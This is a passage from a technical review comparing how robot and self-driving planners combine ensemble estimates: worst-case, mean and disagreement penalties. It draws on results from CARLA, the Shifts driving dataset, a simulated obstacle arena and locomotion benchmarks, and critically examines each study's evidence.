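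This may also explain the near-tie in the 2019 roundabout test, where about 32% of plans left the road under each of the three rules (geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum). If the library had no usable path for many of those scenes, all three rules would fail on them, and the test could not have shown which rule was better.

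## Later tests of robust imitative planning

Filos and colleagues did not report how often their car stood still, so their results cannot show whether an ensemble planner avoids infractions by not moving. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) counted standing still and collisions separately. They used robust imitative planning as a baseline for their own planner, and in their test robust imitative planning failed more often than a single model.

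### Standing still and colliding in traffic

Samsami and colleagues ran the test in CARLA. All the planners learned from the autopilot's drives in Town01, and each then attempted 100 tasks there and 100 in Town02, which was not in the training data. Each task specified the start, the destination and the number of cars and pedestrians. Other starting conditions were random, so the researchers ran each task three times. They counted a task as an "inertia" failure if the car's speed was almost zero for at least 15 seconds before time ran out, and as a collision if it ended in an accident with another car.

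The last column below divides the collisions by the number of tasks in which the car did not get stuck.

| Town | Planner | Stood still | Collided | Collided, if not stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 (training) | Ensemble | 42% | 35% | 60% |
| | Single model | 40% | 25% | 42% |
| | Single model's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| | Samsami and colleagues' planner | 6% | 14% | 15% |
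| Town02 (new) | Ensemble | 43% | 40% | 70% |
| | Single model | 30% | 44% | 63% |
| | Single model's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| | Samsami and colleagues' planner | 7% | 31% | 33% |

If the ensemble were more conservative than the single model, it would stand still more often and collide less often. In the training town it stood still about as often and collided in ten more tasks, so it gained no safety margin at all. In Town02 it got stuck in 13 more tasks and collided in four fewer, which does look like conservatism. But when it kept moving there, it crashed more often than the single model did. It had fewer collisions because it made fewer complete drives, not because it drove better. (The last column is only a rough guide, since the tasks in which a car gets stuck may be harder or easier than the rest.)

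These samples are small. If the two planners were equally good, chance would produce a gap in total failures as large as Town01's (77 against 65) about one time in seventeen, and one as large as Town02's (83 against 74) about one time in eight. With both towns combined, the probability falls to one or two in a hundred. This is fairly good evidence that the ensemble did worse overall, but the evidence that it was more conservative comes from one town.

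Samsami and colleagues do not state how many models their ensemble had or which rule it used to combine the models' scores. The result is therefore evidence against this ensemble, but not specifically against worst-case or average-model planning.

The choice of rule probably has little to do with why the car stands still. Samsami and colleagues attribute it to a known weakness of imitation, in which a network learns from coincidences in the recordings instead of causes. For example, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so a network can learn to predict that it will stay put and ignore the queue or red light that explains why it stopped. Every member of an ensemble trains on recordings of the same expert and can pick up the same habit. If they do, the models agree that the car should stay where it is, and it makes little difference whether the system plans for the worst-case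 model or the average one.

Samsami and colleagues' planner supports this explanation. It takes its path from a single imitative model but sets its speed with a separate small network, whose two inputs mostly describe the car in front. In Town01, this change reduced standing still from 40% to 6% and collisions from 25% to 14%. More caution reduces collisions by adding stops, so it could not have reduced both. In an extreme case, one failed variant of the planner collided in only 4% of the tasks in Town01 but stood still in 77%.

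### The mean and the disagreement penalty on real streets

In *Shifts* (2021), Malinin, Gal and colleagues tested the ensemble on recordings of real traffic. The test was not fully independent, because Panos Tigas and Yarin Gal worked on both *Shifts* and the original planner.

Self-driving cars from the Russian company Yandex recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in six places. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts where another vehicle will go in the next five. The training scenes were all recorded in Moscow in dry weather. The final test has 26,865 more dry-weather Moscow scenes and 9,939 "shifted" scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow.

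Malinin and colleagues adapted the planner to this task as follows:

1. Each model in the ensemble proposes ten paths for the vehicle.
2. Every model scores every path.
3. A combining rule turns each path's scores into one number.
4. The ensemble reports the five paths with the highest numbers, each with a weight.

They compared two rules for the third step, the mean and a rule they called "lower quartile". The second rule is actually the mean minus one standard deviation, which is a disagreement penalty with $\beta=1$. They mention the minimum as a possible rule but give no results for it, so the comparison does not test worst-case planning.

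The ensembles used two kinds of network, a simple recurrent network trained by behavioural cloning (direct imitation of recorded movements) and the deep imitative model of Rhinehart and colleagues. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths in the shifted scenes, with the five predicted paths weighted by the ensemble's own weights.

| Network | One model | Five models, mean | Five models, mean minus one standard deviation |
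|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.407 | 1.299 | 1.303 |
| Deep imitative model | 1.883 | 1.754 | 1.757 |

Using five models instead of one reduced the error by 7 or 8%. Switching between the worst-case and average rules changed it by only 3 or 4 millimetres. The ensemble also clearly increased the CARNOVEL success counts, while the choice of rule made almost no difference to them.

As in the nuScenes test, average distance does not penalise a path that runs between two real options. Malinin and colleagues therefore added a measure based on likelihood, which gives a better score to a model that predicts both turns at a T-junction than to one that predicts driving straight on. The two rules also differed by only about 1% on this measure in the shifted scenes, and each did better than the other with one of the networks. The ensemble's advantage was less consistent, since five deep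 imitative models did slightly worse than one (78.9 against 76.0, where lower is better).

The test gave the rules little chance to differ. They could only rank at most 50 paths that the models had proposed, whereas the driving planner can search for a compromise path that no model would have proposed. Many of the predictions were also easy. In the evaluation scenes, 433,576 vehicles had the tag "stationary", compared with 413,920 for "move forward". When every model predicts that a parked car will stay parked, subtracting their disagreement has no effect.

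### An uncertainty score that could not recognise a new city

Malinin and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty scores could distinguish shifted scenes from familiar ones. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

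In the final test, the five-model ensembles scored between 50.9% and 52.1%. Single models did no worse, at about 52 to 53%. The score was almost useless for this purpose, even though the shift made the predictions worse. With five behavioural-cloning models and the mean rule, for instance, the average error rose from 1.03 metres in familiar scenes to 1.30 metres in shifted ones.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that outcomes may be significantly uncertain in all the scenes. A driver who approaches a T-junction without signalling is as hard to predict in Moscow as in Tel Aviv. If the uncertainty score is high at every such junction, it is a poor indicator of whether the city is new.

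The way they calculated the score makes this explanation plausible. They averaged the combined scores of the five reported paths and reversed the sign, so that a low likelihood meant high uncertainty. Under the mean rule, this score does not include disagreement between the models. It is close to the single-model signal that had already failed to predict crashes for Filos and colleagues, whose more successful detector used the variance between models. Under the penalty rule, the score includes disagreement but mixes it with the average likelihood, which may hide it. These results are therefore strong evidence against using likelihood as a detector, but much weaker evidence against using disagreement.

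In the weather-forecasting part of *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues trained ten models to predict temperature and tested them on unfamiliar climates and seasons. A score that mixed outcome uncertainty with disagreement between the models reached a ROC-AUC of 66%, while two measures of disagreement alone reached 78% and 80%. The models were ensembles of decision trees that used tabular weather data, so the result may not carry over to driving.

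Later detectors did better on the driving scenes, so the information needed for detection was available. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared the features that a prediction network extracts from a scene with those from the training scenes, to measure how unusual they were. In a comparison in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), this detector reached 56.8% and the paper's own detector reached 71.0%.

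De Vita and colleagues' method needs only one prediction model. They trained an extra output network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed movement from the first half. In a new scene, the true second half is already known, so they can calculate the prediction error and use how strongly it would push the network's internal values to change as the uncertainty score. Given a familiar and an unfamiliar scene, this score ranks the unfamiliar one as more unusual 71% of the time. The prediction error alone does so only 51% of the time, so a scene can be unfamiliar without being especially hard to predict. The uncertainty score is still wrong in 29% of pairs, which is too often for a car to brake on this signal alone.

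A warning that a prediction is wrong may be more useful to a car than a warning that the city is new. Wiederer and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, because a prediction can look certain in a novel scene and be unreliable in a familiar one. The uncertainty score in *Shifts* was much better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting new cities. Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. The average was 0.26 metres for an ensemble of five behavioural-cloning models, compared with about 0.54 if the predictions were replaced in random order. A single model did nearly as well relative to its own errors (0.29 against 0.58), so most of this ability did not come from using an ensemble.

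### CARNOVEL two years later

*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports better CARNOVEL results for DGP, a planner without an ensemble. DGP uses camera images to predict several possible goals for the car, then uses the shape of the road and a simple physical model of the car to work out a path to each one. The table compares DGP with the worst-case version of robust imitative planning and gives infractions in the benchmark's own units.

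| Family | Success, DGP | Success, worst case | Infractions, DGP | Infractions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 82.9% | 87.1% | 1.49 | 4.91 |
| Busy town | 76.4% | 62.7% | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| Hills | 100% | 87.5% | 0.00 | 1.83 |
| Roundabouts | 80.0% | 42.0% | 4.44 | 4.32 |

DGP succeeded at almost twice as many roundabouts. Switching from the average to the worst-case rule had raised the success rate there by only four points. If the comparison is fair, knowing the shape of the road helps far more at a roundabout than choosing the right rule for combining models. However, DGP had more infractions than the worst-case planner in the busy town, although the 2022 table prints DGP's figure in bold as the best.

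The comparison may not be fair. For abnormal turns and the busy town, the 2022 figures for robust imitative planning exactly match the 2020 worst-case figures, including the error margins, so the researchers evidently copied them instead of rerunning the planner. They ran DGP in CARLA 0.9.6 and warn that results from earlier versions are no longer comparable because the graphics and pedestrian behaviour changed in that version. Filos and colleagues do not name the version they used.

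The distances also look odd. At roundabouts, DGP completed far more trips than the worst-case planner but drove an average of 126 metres per trip, compared with the worst-case planner's 217. Either the routes were different or the worst-case planner drove a long way after missing its exit.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between planning for the worst-case model and planning for the average model on a current driving model. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) probably came closest in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plan, to generate 128 candidate paths for each scene. A simple safety rule based on the spread of these paths raised their driving score by 1.7%, but they did not compare worst-case and average planning.

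Cost may be one reason for the gap. *Mimir* (2025) objects that ensemble planners are much more expensive to deploy because engineers must train several models. This is less of an obstacle in research. *PlanT 2.0* trained its planner three times with different random seeds, which produced a small ensemble. Each run took about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards. The planner outputs a path without a likelihood, so a test of the two rules would first need a way to score other paths. The test would also need to penalise slow driving, which CARLA's first public leaderboard did not do, according to *PlanT 2.0*.

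### Why the tests disagree

The ensemble beat a single model in CARNOVEL and, on most measures, in *Shifts*, but did worse than the single model in Samsami and colleagues' test. Traffic is part of the explanation. Samsami and colleagues describe their towns as busy, usually with a car ahead near traffic lights, and a car that held a constant speed crashed in 71% of tasks. Even in its training town, the single model avoided both kinds of failure in only 35 tasks out of 100. The main difficulty was reacting to other cars on ordinary roads, and an ensemble helps little when its members share the same weakness. Dense traffic can't be the whole explanation, because in CARNOVEL's busy town the worst-case planner succeeded in 63% of trips and the single model in 47%.

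The rule for combining the models may also have mattered. Adding models makes the minimum more pessimistic but should affect the mean less. In *Shifts*, increasing the number of models from three to five under the mean rule changed the average error in shifted scenes by 2 centimetres or less. Samsami and colleagues give neither the rule nor the number of models, so they may have used the minimum over a large ensemble. That could explain the extra standing still in Town02, but not the extra collisions in Town01.

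The largest difference is that *Shifts* tests prediction, while CARLA tests control. In *Shifts*, a bad prediction raises the average error but doesn't affect the next scene. In CARLA, the car's actions change its later inputs. If it stops without good reason, its next input shows a stationary car, which can lead an imitation model to keep it stopped. A slight bias toward waiting, too small to notice in a table of prediction errors, could therefore keep the car in place until its time runs out.

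## A simulated robot told to avoid what its models disagree about

On recorded traffic, subtracting a penalty for disagreement between models made almost no difference. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested such a penalty on a simulated robot that had to cross an arena without hitting anything. The robot crashed more often as the planner weighted this penalty more heavily. When the planner penalised closeness to obstacles instead, the crashes almost disappeared.

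### The arena and the planner

The arena is a square 10 metres across. Each episode has a new random layout of eight fixed round obstacles and four moving ones, which travel at up to 0.6 metres per second and bounce off the walls. The goal is at least 4 metres from the start. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits an obstacle or uses up its 200 steps.

The robot has a simulated lidar, a sensor that uses beams of light to measure the distance to the nearest surface in 32 directions, up to 5 metres away. The lidar does not measure how fast or in which direction the obstacles are moving, so the task is partially observable, meaning that the robot's sensors miss some of what determines the outcome.

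At each step the planner draws 50 random sequences of ten actions. A learned model predicts the path $\tau$ that each sequence would produce, and the planner computes its cost:

$$C(\tau)=d_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+0.01\sum_t\|a_t\|^2+\lambda R(\tau).$$

The first term is the distance left to the goal after ten steps. The second penalizes large actions $a_t$. $R$ is a risk penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total, then plans again.

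Wang compared four versions of $R$:

- **Disagreement:** the spread of the states predicted by an ensemble of three models, averaged over the ten steps.
- **Lidar distance:** a penalty that grows as the shortest distance to an obstacle along the predicted path shrinks. The planner uses the obstacles' observed positions and treats them as standing still.
- **Time to collision:** a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer in time to coming within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
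- **Collision predictor:** the summed output of a small network that estimates the chance of a crash at each step. Wang trained it on about 50,000 steps from past episodes, each labelled by whether a crash followed.

Disagreement here is about motion, whereas in the driving planners it was about a plan's score.

### More weight on disagreement, more collisions

Without a risk penalty, the robot crashed in 26% of 200 episodes. The table shows crash rates on the same layouts with each penalty. The last column gives each signal's ROC-AUC for telling collision states from safe ones.

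| Penalty | Crashes, $\lambda=1$ | Crashes, $\lambda=5$ | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 30% | 34% | 60% |
| Collision predictor | 16% | 14% | 97% |
| Time to collision | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Lidar distance | 4% | 1% | 100% |

The improvements from the other three penalties are too large to be chance. The harm from the disagreement penalty is less certain. Crashes rose from 52 to 68 in 200 episodes, and if these were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Because the layouts were the same, a more sensitive test is possible, but Wang does not report one for this comparison. The disagreement penalty clearly did not greatly reduce crashes, as the others did, and it probably increased them.

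Wang's comparison of the penalties omits how often the robot reached the goal and how long it took, so it cannot show how cautious each penalty made the robot. At a weight of 5, the lidar penalty outweighs the goal term whenever an obstacle is within 0.7 metres. Some of the reduction to 1% may therefore come from the robot avoiding gaps and running out of time.

### Predictable routes close to obstacles

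Wang attributes this to disagreement and danger being high in different places. The models disagree where the next state is hard to predict, such as in parts of the arena with little training data. Danger is highest at the edge of an obstacle, where a small change in steering turns a miss into a crash.

Across about 50,000 states that the robot visited, the models' disagreement correlated only weakly with closeness to an obstacle, at 0.11. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang suggests that a moving obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has observed it, so the models agree about what will happen close to it.

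A made-up example shows how the penalty can do harm. One route crosses open floor and would leave the robot 3 metres from the goal. Another goes through a narrow gap and would leave it 3.5 metres away. The models' predictions have a spread of 0.8 on the open floor, where they had little training data, and 0.2 in the gap. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the open floor. With a weight of 5, the open floor scores 7 and the gap scores 4.5, and the planner chooses the gap because it picks the lower score. The score does not include the distance to the obstacles on either side.

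A correlation near zero would make crashes more common only if the predictable routes were also more dangerous, as they are in this example. Wang says this happened in narrow corridors, but supports the claim with a map of one episode rather than a count of the routes the robot took.

A measure summed over all of a model's predictions can also obscure the ones that matter for safety. In a simulated task from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), an agent with a corrupted belief about which goal was active walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes. The model's total prediction error did not distinguish these episodes from the successful ones.

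### Weaknesses of the experiment

The planner's score for a plan accounts for obstacles only through the disagreement penalty. When that penalty's weight is zero, the robot heads for the goal as if the arena were empty. The penalty was therefore the robot's only means of avoiding obstacles, whereas an engineer would normally add it to a score that already penalises collisions. Wang did not test that combination. Worst-case planning over the three models would have had the same problem, because each model's score for a plan would still be little more than a distance to the goal.

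There may also be a simpler reason for the low correlation. According to the paper's appendix, each model in the ensemble takes only the robot's own position, heading, velocities and action as input, and predicts only its next position, heading and velocities. The obstacles are in new random places in every episode, so the models would have no information about where they are, and their disagreement could hardly follow the danger. But the appendix lists the same inputs for the collision predictor, and it is hard to see how that network could reach a ROC-AUC of 97% without that information. Either the appendix leaves out an input or one of the results has another explanation.

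Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. The 26% crash rate without a penalty matches none of the rates that Wang gives for the four types of model tested with this planner (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%). The training set reportedly has about 57,000 steps from 200 episodes, but 200 episodes of 200 steps each could supply only 40,000. The perfect ROC-AUC for lidar distance is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator registers a crash when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, so the true distance is almost the definition of a crash.

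This workshop paper by one researcher covers one simulated arena, and its three models give only a rough estimate of disagreement. Wang limits the claim to partially observable tasks with sharp penalties, and says that disagreement penalties "behave more sensibly" where the robot can observe everything and motion is smooth. In the robustness tests, Wang varies the planner, the amount of data and the type of model, but doesn't try the disagreement penalty in a fully observable arena.

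### Slowing down where collision predictions vary

Caution about uncertainty had worked better in earlier experiments. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted a robot to learn from its own crashes without wrecking itself. Their networks take a small camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predict whether the robot will crash. They trained an ensemble of networks and used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, so that each one gives a range of predictions.

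If $\bar f$ is the average raw output and $\sigma_f$ its standard deviation, the cautious estimate of the crash probability is

$$\tilde P = L(\bar f+\lambda_{\text{std}}\,\sigma_f),$$

where the logistic function $L$ turns any number into a probability. The planner multiplies $\tilde P$ by the square of the robot's speed and a fixed weight to get the collision cost. For instance, an average output of −2 means a crash probability of 12%. If the standard deviation is 1.5 and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ is 1, the cautious estimate is 38%. The collision cost triples, and the planner can reduce it by slowing down.

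In simulation, a drone with this rule had slower crashes during training than one that ignored uncertainty. With too large a $\lambda_{\text{std}}$, it never reached its target speed. A real drone with the rule had fewer crashes, especially fast ones, but took longer to approach its target speed. A small radio-controlled car with the rule had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than one without it, and drove at a similar speed. That result comes from only two runs per setting. After training, both versions of the car completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision.

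The rule might have helped simply by making the drone slower everywhere. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and worsened performance. A constant of 100 made the drone much safer but much worse at its task. Increasing the weight on collisions did not make training safer. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate helped the drone be cautious in the right places. However, Kahn and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic estimates would leave the drone "perpetually scared".

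### Avoiding pedestrians in simulation

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended this method to moving obstacles that stood in for pedestrians. Five networks made 20 predictions each, with different parts switched off, for each of 11 possible moves. The planner chose the move with the lowest value of

$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+25\,\bar P+2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

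where $\bar P$ is the average predicted crash probability, $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the variance of the predictions and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. The variance of a set of probabilities cannot exceed about 0.25, so the uncertainty penalty can reach 50, while the penalty for a certain crash is 25. Lütjens and colleagues did not tie the penalty to speed, because stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

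The system was trained with an obstacle that cooperates in avoiding collisions, and then the robot's sensor data was interfered with. The table gives the variance summed over the 11 moves.

| Test condition | Summed variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 |
| Added noise | 0.820 |
| Obstacle's velocity missing | 1.37 |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 |
| Obstacle's position missing | 2.41 |

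The robot had fewer collisions than a version without the variance penalty in three of the four unfamiliar conditions. When one in five observations was missing, the two had similar numbers of collisions, but the version without the penalty took longer to reach the goal, so the extra caution did not always slow the robot down.

All four conditions were sensor faults, but the work was motivated by the danger of a pedestrian who behaves unlike those in the training data. When Lütjens and colleagues tested an uncooperative obstacle, which poses this kind of danger, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the obstacle's movement may not have been unfamiliar to the networks, or that dropout makes the networks over-confident.

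### Disagreement about motion and disagreement about danger

Kahn and Lütjens penalised uncertainty about whether the robot would crash, while Wang penalised uncertainty about how it would move. One kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. Suppose a crash means coming within 5 centimetres of a post, and three models predict that the robot will pass it at 2, 4 and 9 centimetres. Their predictions of its position are almost the same, but two predict a crash and one doesn't. On an empty floor, the models' predictions of its position might be a metre apart, but none would predict a crash. A penalty on disagreement about motion would therefore steer the robot away from the empty floor and towards the post.

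Disagreement about motion can still be useful alongside a separate measure of danger. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a driving policy inside a learned model of motorway traffic. The training objective already penalised closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings. They found that adding a penalty on the model's uncertainty about the next state substantially improved the driving. Without this penalty, a policy can exploit the model's mistakes by choosing actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

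Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) combined the two kinds of information for a robot arm in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their system treats a predicted situation as a failure if a trained classifier labels it as one, or if an ensemble's disagreement about the next state exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using familiar data so that familiar movements would rarely exceed it. In both projects, the danger measure covers known hazards, and the motion uncertainty limits how much the system relies on predictions it has little data for. Wang used a disagreement penalty without a danger measure.

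Uncertainty about motion is also more relevant when it concerns the obstacles. In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated hospital robot a map of nearby obstacles, their estimated movement and the uncertainty of those estimates. The robot navigated better than versions without the uncertainty estimates.

However, predicting danger directly requires training data that includes danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. Their training footage almost always ended safely. When started half a second before 100 real crashes, they generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. A model that was also trained on accident videos generated a collision in 86% of them, but it did so in 8% of safe clips from the same collection too. Two models that both miss about nine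 crashes in ten will usually agree, so neither their disagreement nor the worse of their two predictions would give much warning.

A robot can get this training data without crashing if the networks predict distance instead of collisions. Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, trained a network to predict the smallest distance to an obstacle along a planned path and the uncertainty of that prediction. They used lidar during training to calculate the distance for paths that the robot never took. They then tested their planner among stationary obstacles on a real wheeled robot that navigated with a single camera. It crashed in 3 of 90 runs, compared with 39 of 90 for an earlier planner, and drove more than twice as fast on average. The earlier planner also predicted distance with uncertainty, so the improvement came from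 other changes, including a memory of recent images.

### Checking a signal against recorded outcomes

Wang recommends testing any risk signal before a planner uses it. The engineer computes the signal for a set of recorded situations with known outcomes and rejects it if its correlation with collisions is weaker than 0.3 or its ROC-AUC is below 65%. Wang's disagreement signal, at 0.11 and 60%, fails both tests. A signal that passes gets the smallest penalty weight that meets the safety target. The engineer keeps checking it during operation, because the penalty changes where the robot goes and the earlier recordings may no longer be representative.

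The recorded outcome has to be the one the planner is meant to prevent. On real driving data, for instance, uncertainty scores that were no better than chance for detecting new cities were still useful for finding wrong predictions.

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, ran a similar check on six published systems that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They tested which signals predicted a collision within the next three actions. Signals from each system's own scores, such as how evenly it rated its options, had ROC-AUCs of 30% to 67%, compared with 76% to 83% for distances from a depth camera and 86% to 98% for a record of where the robot had already been blocked. Each system's scores came from that system alone, so the result is not direct evidence about ensemble disagreement, but it shows that a system's own uncertainty can be a poor guide to collisions.

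Pham and colleagues then used the depth and movement signals to block risky forward steps and steer the robot around obstacles. In five systems, this removed 62 to 98% of the steps that hit something and raised the share of successful trips by 7 to 29 percentage points. Most of the extra successes came from robots that would otherwise have got stuck against an obstacle, so avoiding collisions also improved progress. (The simulator counted a collision whenever it cut a forward movement short, and all the obstacles were fixed.)

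For one system, the movement record had a higher ROC-AUC than depth (89% against 81%), but depth was better for avoiding collisions. Using only the movement record raised successful trips from 50.5% to 57.6%, but the share of trips without any collision stayed at 29.1%, because the record can flag a forward step only after the robot has been blocked there. Using only depth raised successful trips to just 52.9%, but collision-free ones to 39.2%.

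## Minimum, mean and disagreement penalty in simulated locomotion and manipulation

Penalising disagreement probably made Wang's robot crash more often, but in other simulated tasks caution about model uncertainty has clearly helped. In several experiments from 2026, researchers changed only how a system combined its ensemble's estimates. The best way to combine them depended mostly on whether a failure ends the task, whether the system can learn from its mistakes, and whether the ensemble's members make the same errors.

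The robots in these experiments walk, push blocks, reach for targets or find their way through rooms. The researchers counted completed tasks or measured "return", the total points a robot earns in one episode. They did not count collisions with people, so a better score is not evidence that a robot is safer around people.

### How a search finds a model's mistakes

Like Wang's robot, most of these robots search random action sequences for one with a low predicted cost, such as the distance left to a goal. Their planners draw a few hundred sequences, then draw new ones close to the best, and repeat this up to 30 times.

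A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its real cost plus an error:

$$c(a)=c_{\text{real}}(a)+\epsilon(a).$$

Suppose $N$ plans are equally good in reality, and the errors in their estimated values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is too high by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. This formula runs a little high; the exact average is $1.5\sigma$ for 10 plans and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000. Searching more plans therefore raises the chosen plan's estimated value without improving the plan. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Only errors that differ between plans cause it, because a constant offset doesn't change their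 ranking.

*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a navigation task called Wall, where success peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 35.6% by round 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a test for this problem that runs the planner's current plan after every round. Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner replaced working plans with overrated ones often enough to need repair by the paper's standard. The other six did so on at most 8% of the problems they had solved in some round.

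Some failures occur because the search never tries a good plan, not because the model overrates a bad one. Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked how the planner's own model scored it. In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the model scored the known solution better than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, but the search had never tried it. On a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the model never scored the known solution best. The cost measure itself was sound there, since it separated successes from failures with a ROC-AUC of 94% when applied to real outcomes. Applied to the model's predictions, it scored 54%, which is close to guessing.

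Combining several models mainly helps with ranking errors, such as those on Metaworld. But the kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models' weights at lower precision, most of those models' failures also became ranking errors.

### What averaging removes

Evers, Meo and colleagues (*Efficient TDMPC*, 2026) tested whether averaging makes a planner less able to exploit errors. Their system has four networks that predict motion and two value networks, which estimate the points the robot will earn after the planned actions end. They planned from recorded situations in four tasks, once with a single network of each type and once with the average over all of them, then tried the plans in the simulator.

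The plans chosen with single networks scored very high on those same networks. In the simulator they earned much less, and often did worse than the robot's policy, a network that picks actions directly without searching. The plans chosen with the average had a smaller predicted advantage over the policy, and their advantage in the simulator was closer to the prediction. This is good evidence that averaging reduces exploitation, although the simulator supplied only the first three steps and the learned value networks estimated everything after that.

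Averaging also improved learning. Adding an ensemble of two, four or eight motion networks to an earlier system raised the area under its learning curve by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively. This area is larger when a system learns faster or scores higher.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested the choice of plan separately from the search for plans. In each situation they took a fixed set of 128 of the planner's final candidate plans, ran them all in the simulator, and checked which plan would have been chosen under each rule. They first put each model's costs on a common scale so that a model with larger numbers could not dominate. Choosing by the average of three models gave better plans than choosing by a single model in 16 of 18 configurations of model, task and training method.

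However, the typical gain was small, closing 2.2% of the gap between a model's choices and the choices it would make if it knew every plan's real outcome. Shared errors probably explain much of this, because the three models started from the same released network and trained on the same data, with different random seeds. Lu and colleagues found that, on the plans that were truly best in each situation, the independent share of two models' errors was between 0 and 28%.

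A short calculation shows how much this matters. If three models' errors each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$ with one another, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2r}{3}}.$$

Averaging three models shrinks the error by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated. One of the models on PushT had an independent share of 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging three models shrinks the error by only 7%, and averaging more could shrink it by at most 11%.

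Lu and colleagues found that the gain from averaging was larger when the models shared less of their error. When they combined models from three different training methods instead of three random seeds, both the gain and the share of error that was independent between models rose in all six pairs of model and task, though no single increase in gain was statistically significant. Like averaging, taking the minimum or penalising disagreement does not correct errors that the models share.

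### When a fall ends the episode

The best results for pessimism come from walking robots whose episode ends when they fall. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planner, GTP, that predicts the return of each plan with five motion networks. GTP combines their estimates when choosing actions and when computing training targets, the values its other networks learn to predict. By default it uses the maximum for acting, which encourages the robot to try new things, and the median for targets.

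This scheme did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot, because small prediction errors built up over the plan until the robot became unstable and fell. The maximum made this worse, because it favours plans that score highly on only one of the five networks. Using the median for acting and the minimum for training targets gave a much higher return. The researchers kept the optimistic scheme for tasks that do not end early.

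The Ant comparison changed both rules at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Neither scheme used the minimum for acting. The winning scheme used the median, which leaves out both the most pessimistic and the most optimistic network.

A test on a two-legged walker suggests that the cautious rule for training targets contributed more to the return than the more optimistic rule for acting. Replacing the cautious rule reduced the return from 5,546 to 3,567. Replacing the optimistic rule reduced it only to 5,238, a difference within the noise of five runs, though the robot learned more slowly. Using one motion network instead of five reduced it to 1,998. As in the driving tests, having an ensemble mattered more than how the planner combined its scores while acting.

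*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the minimum. Its robot searches three steps ahead with one motion model, then adds the lowest of ten value estimates for the state it expects to reach. The paper compares this method with two less pessimistic versions. One used the mean of the ten estimates while planning but kept the minimum in training. The other used the lower of two randomly chosen estimates. The table gives the original score and the change under each version.

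| Set of tasks | Minimum of ten | Mean while planning | Minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (five simulated robots) | 1.54 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.58 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.59 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.81 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

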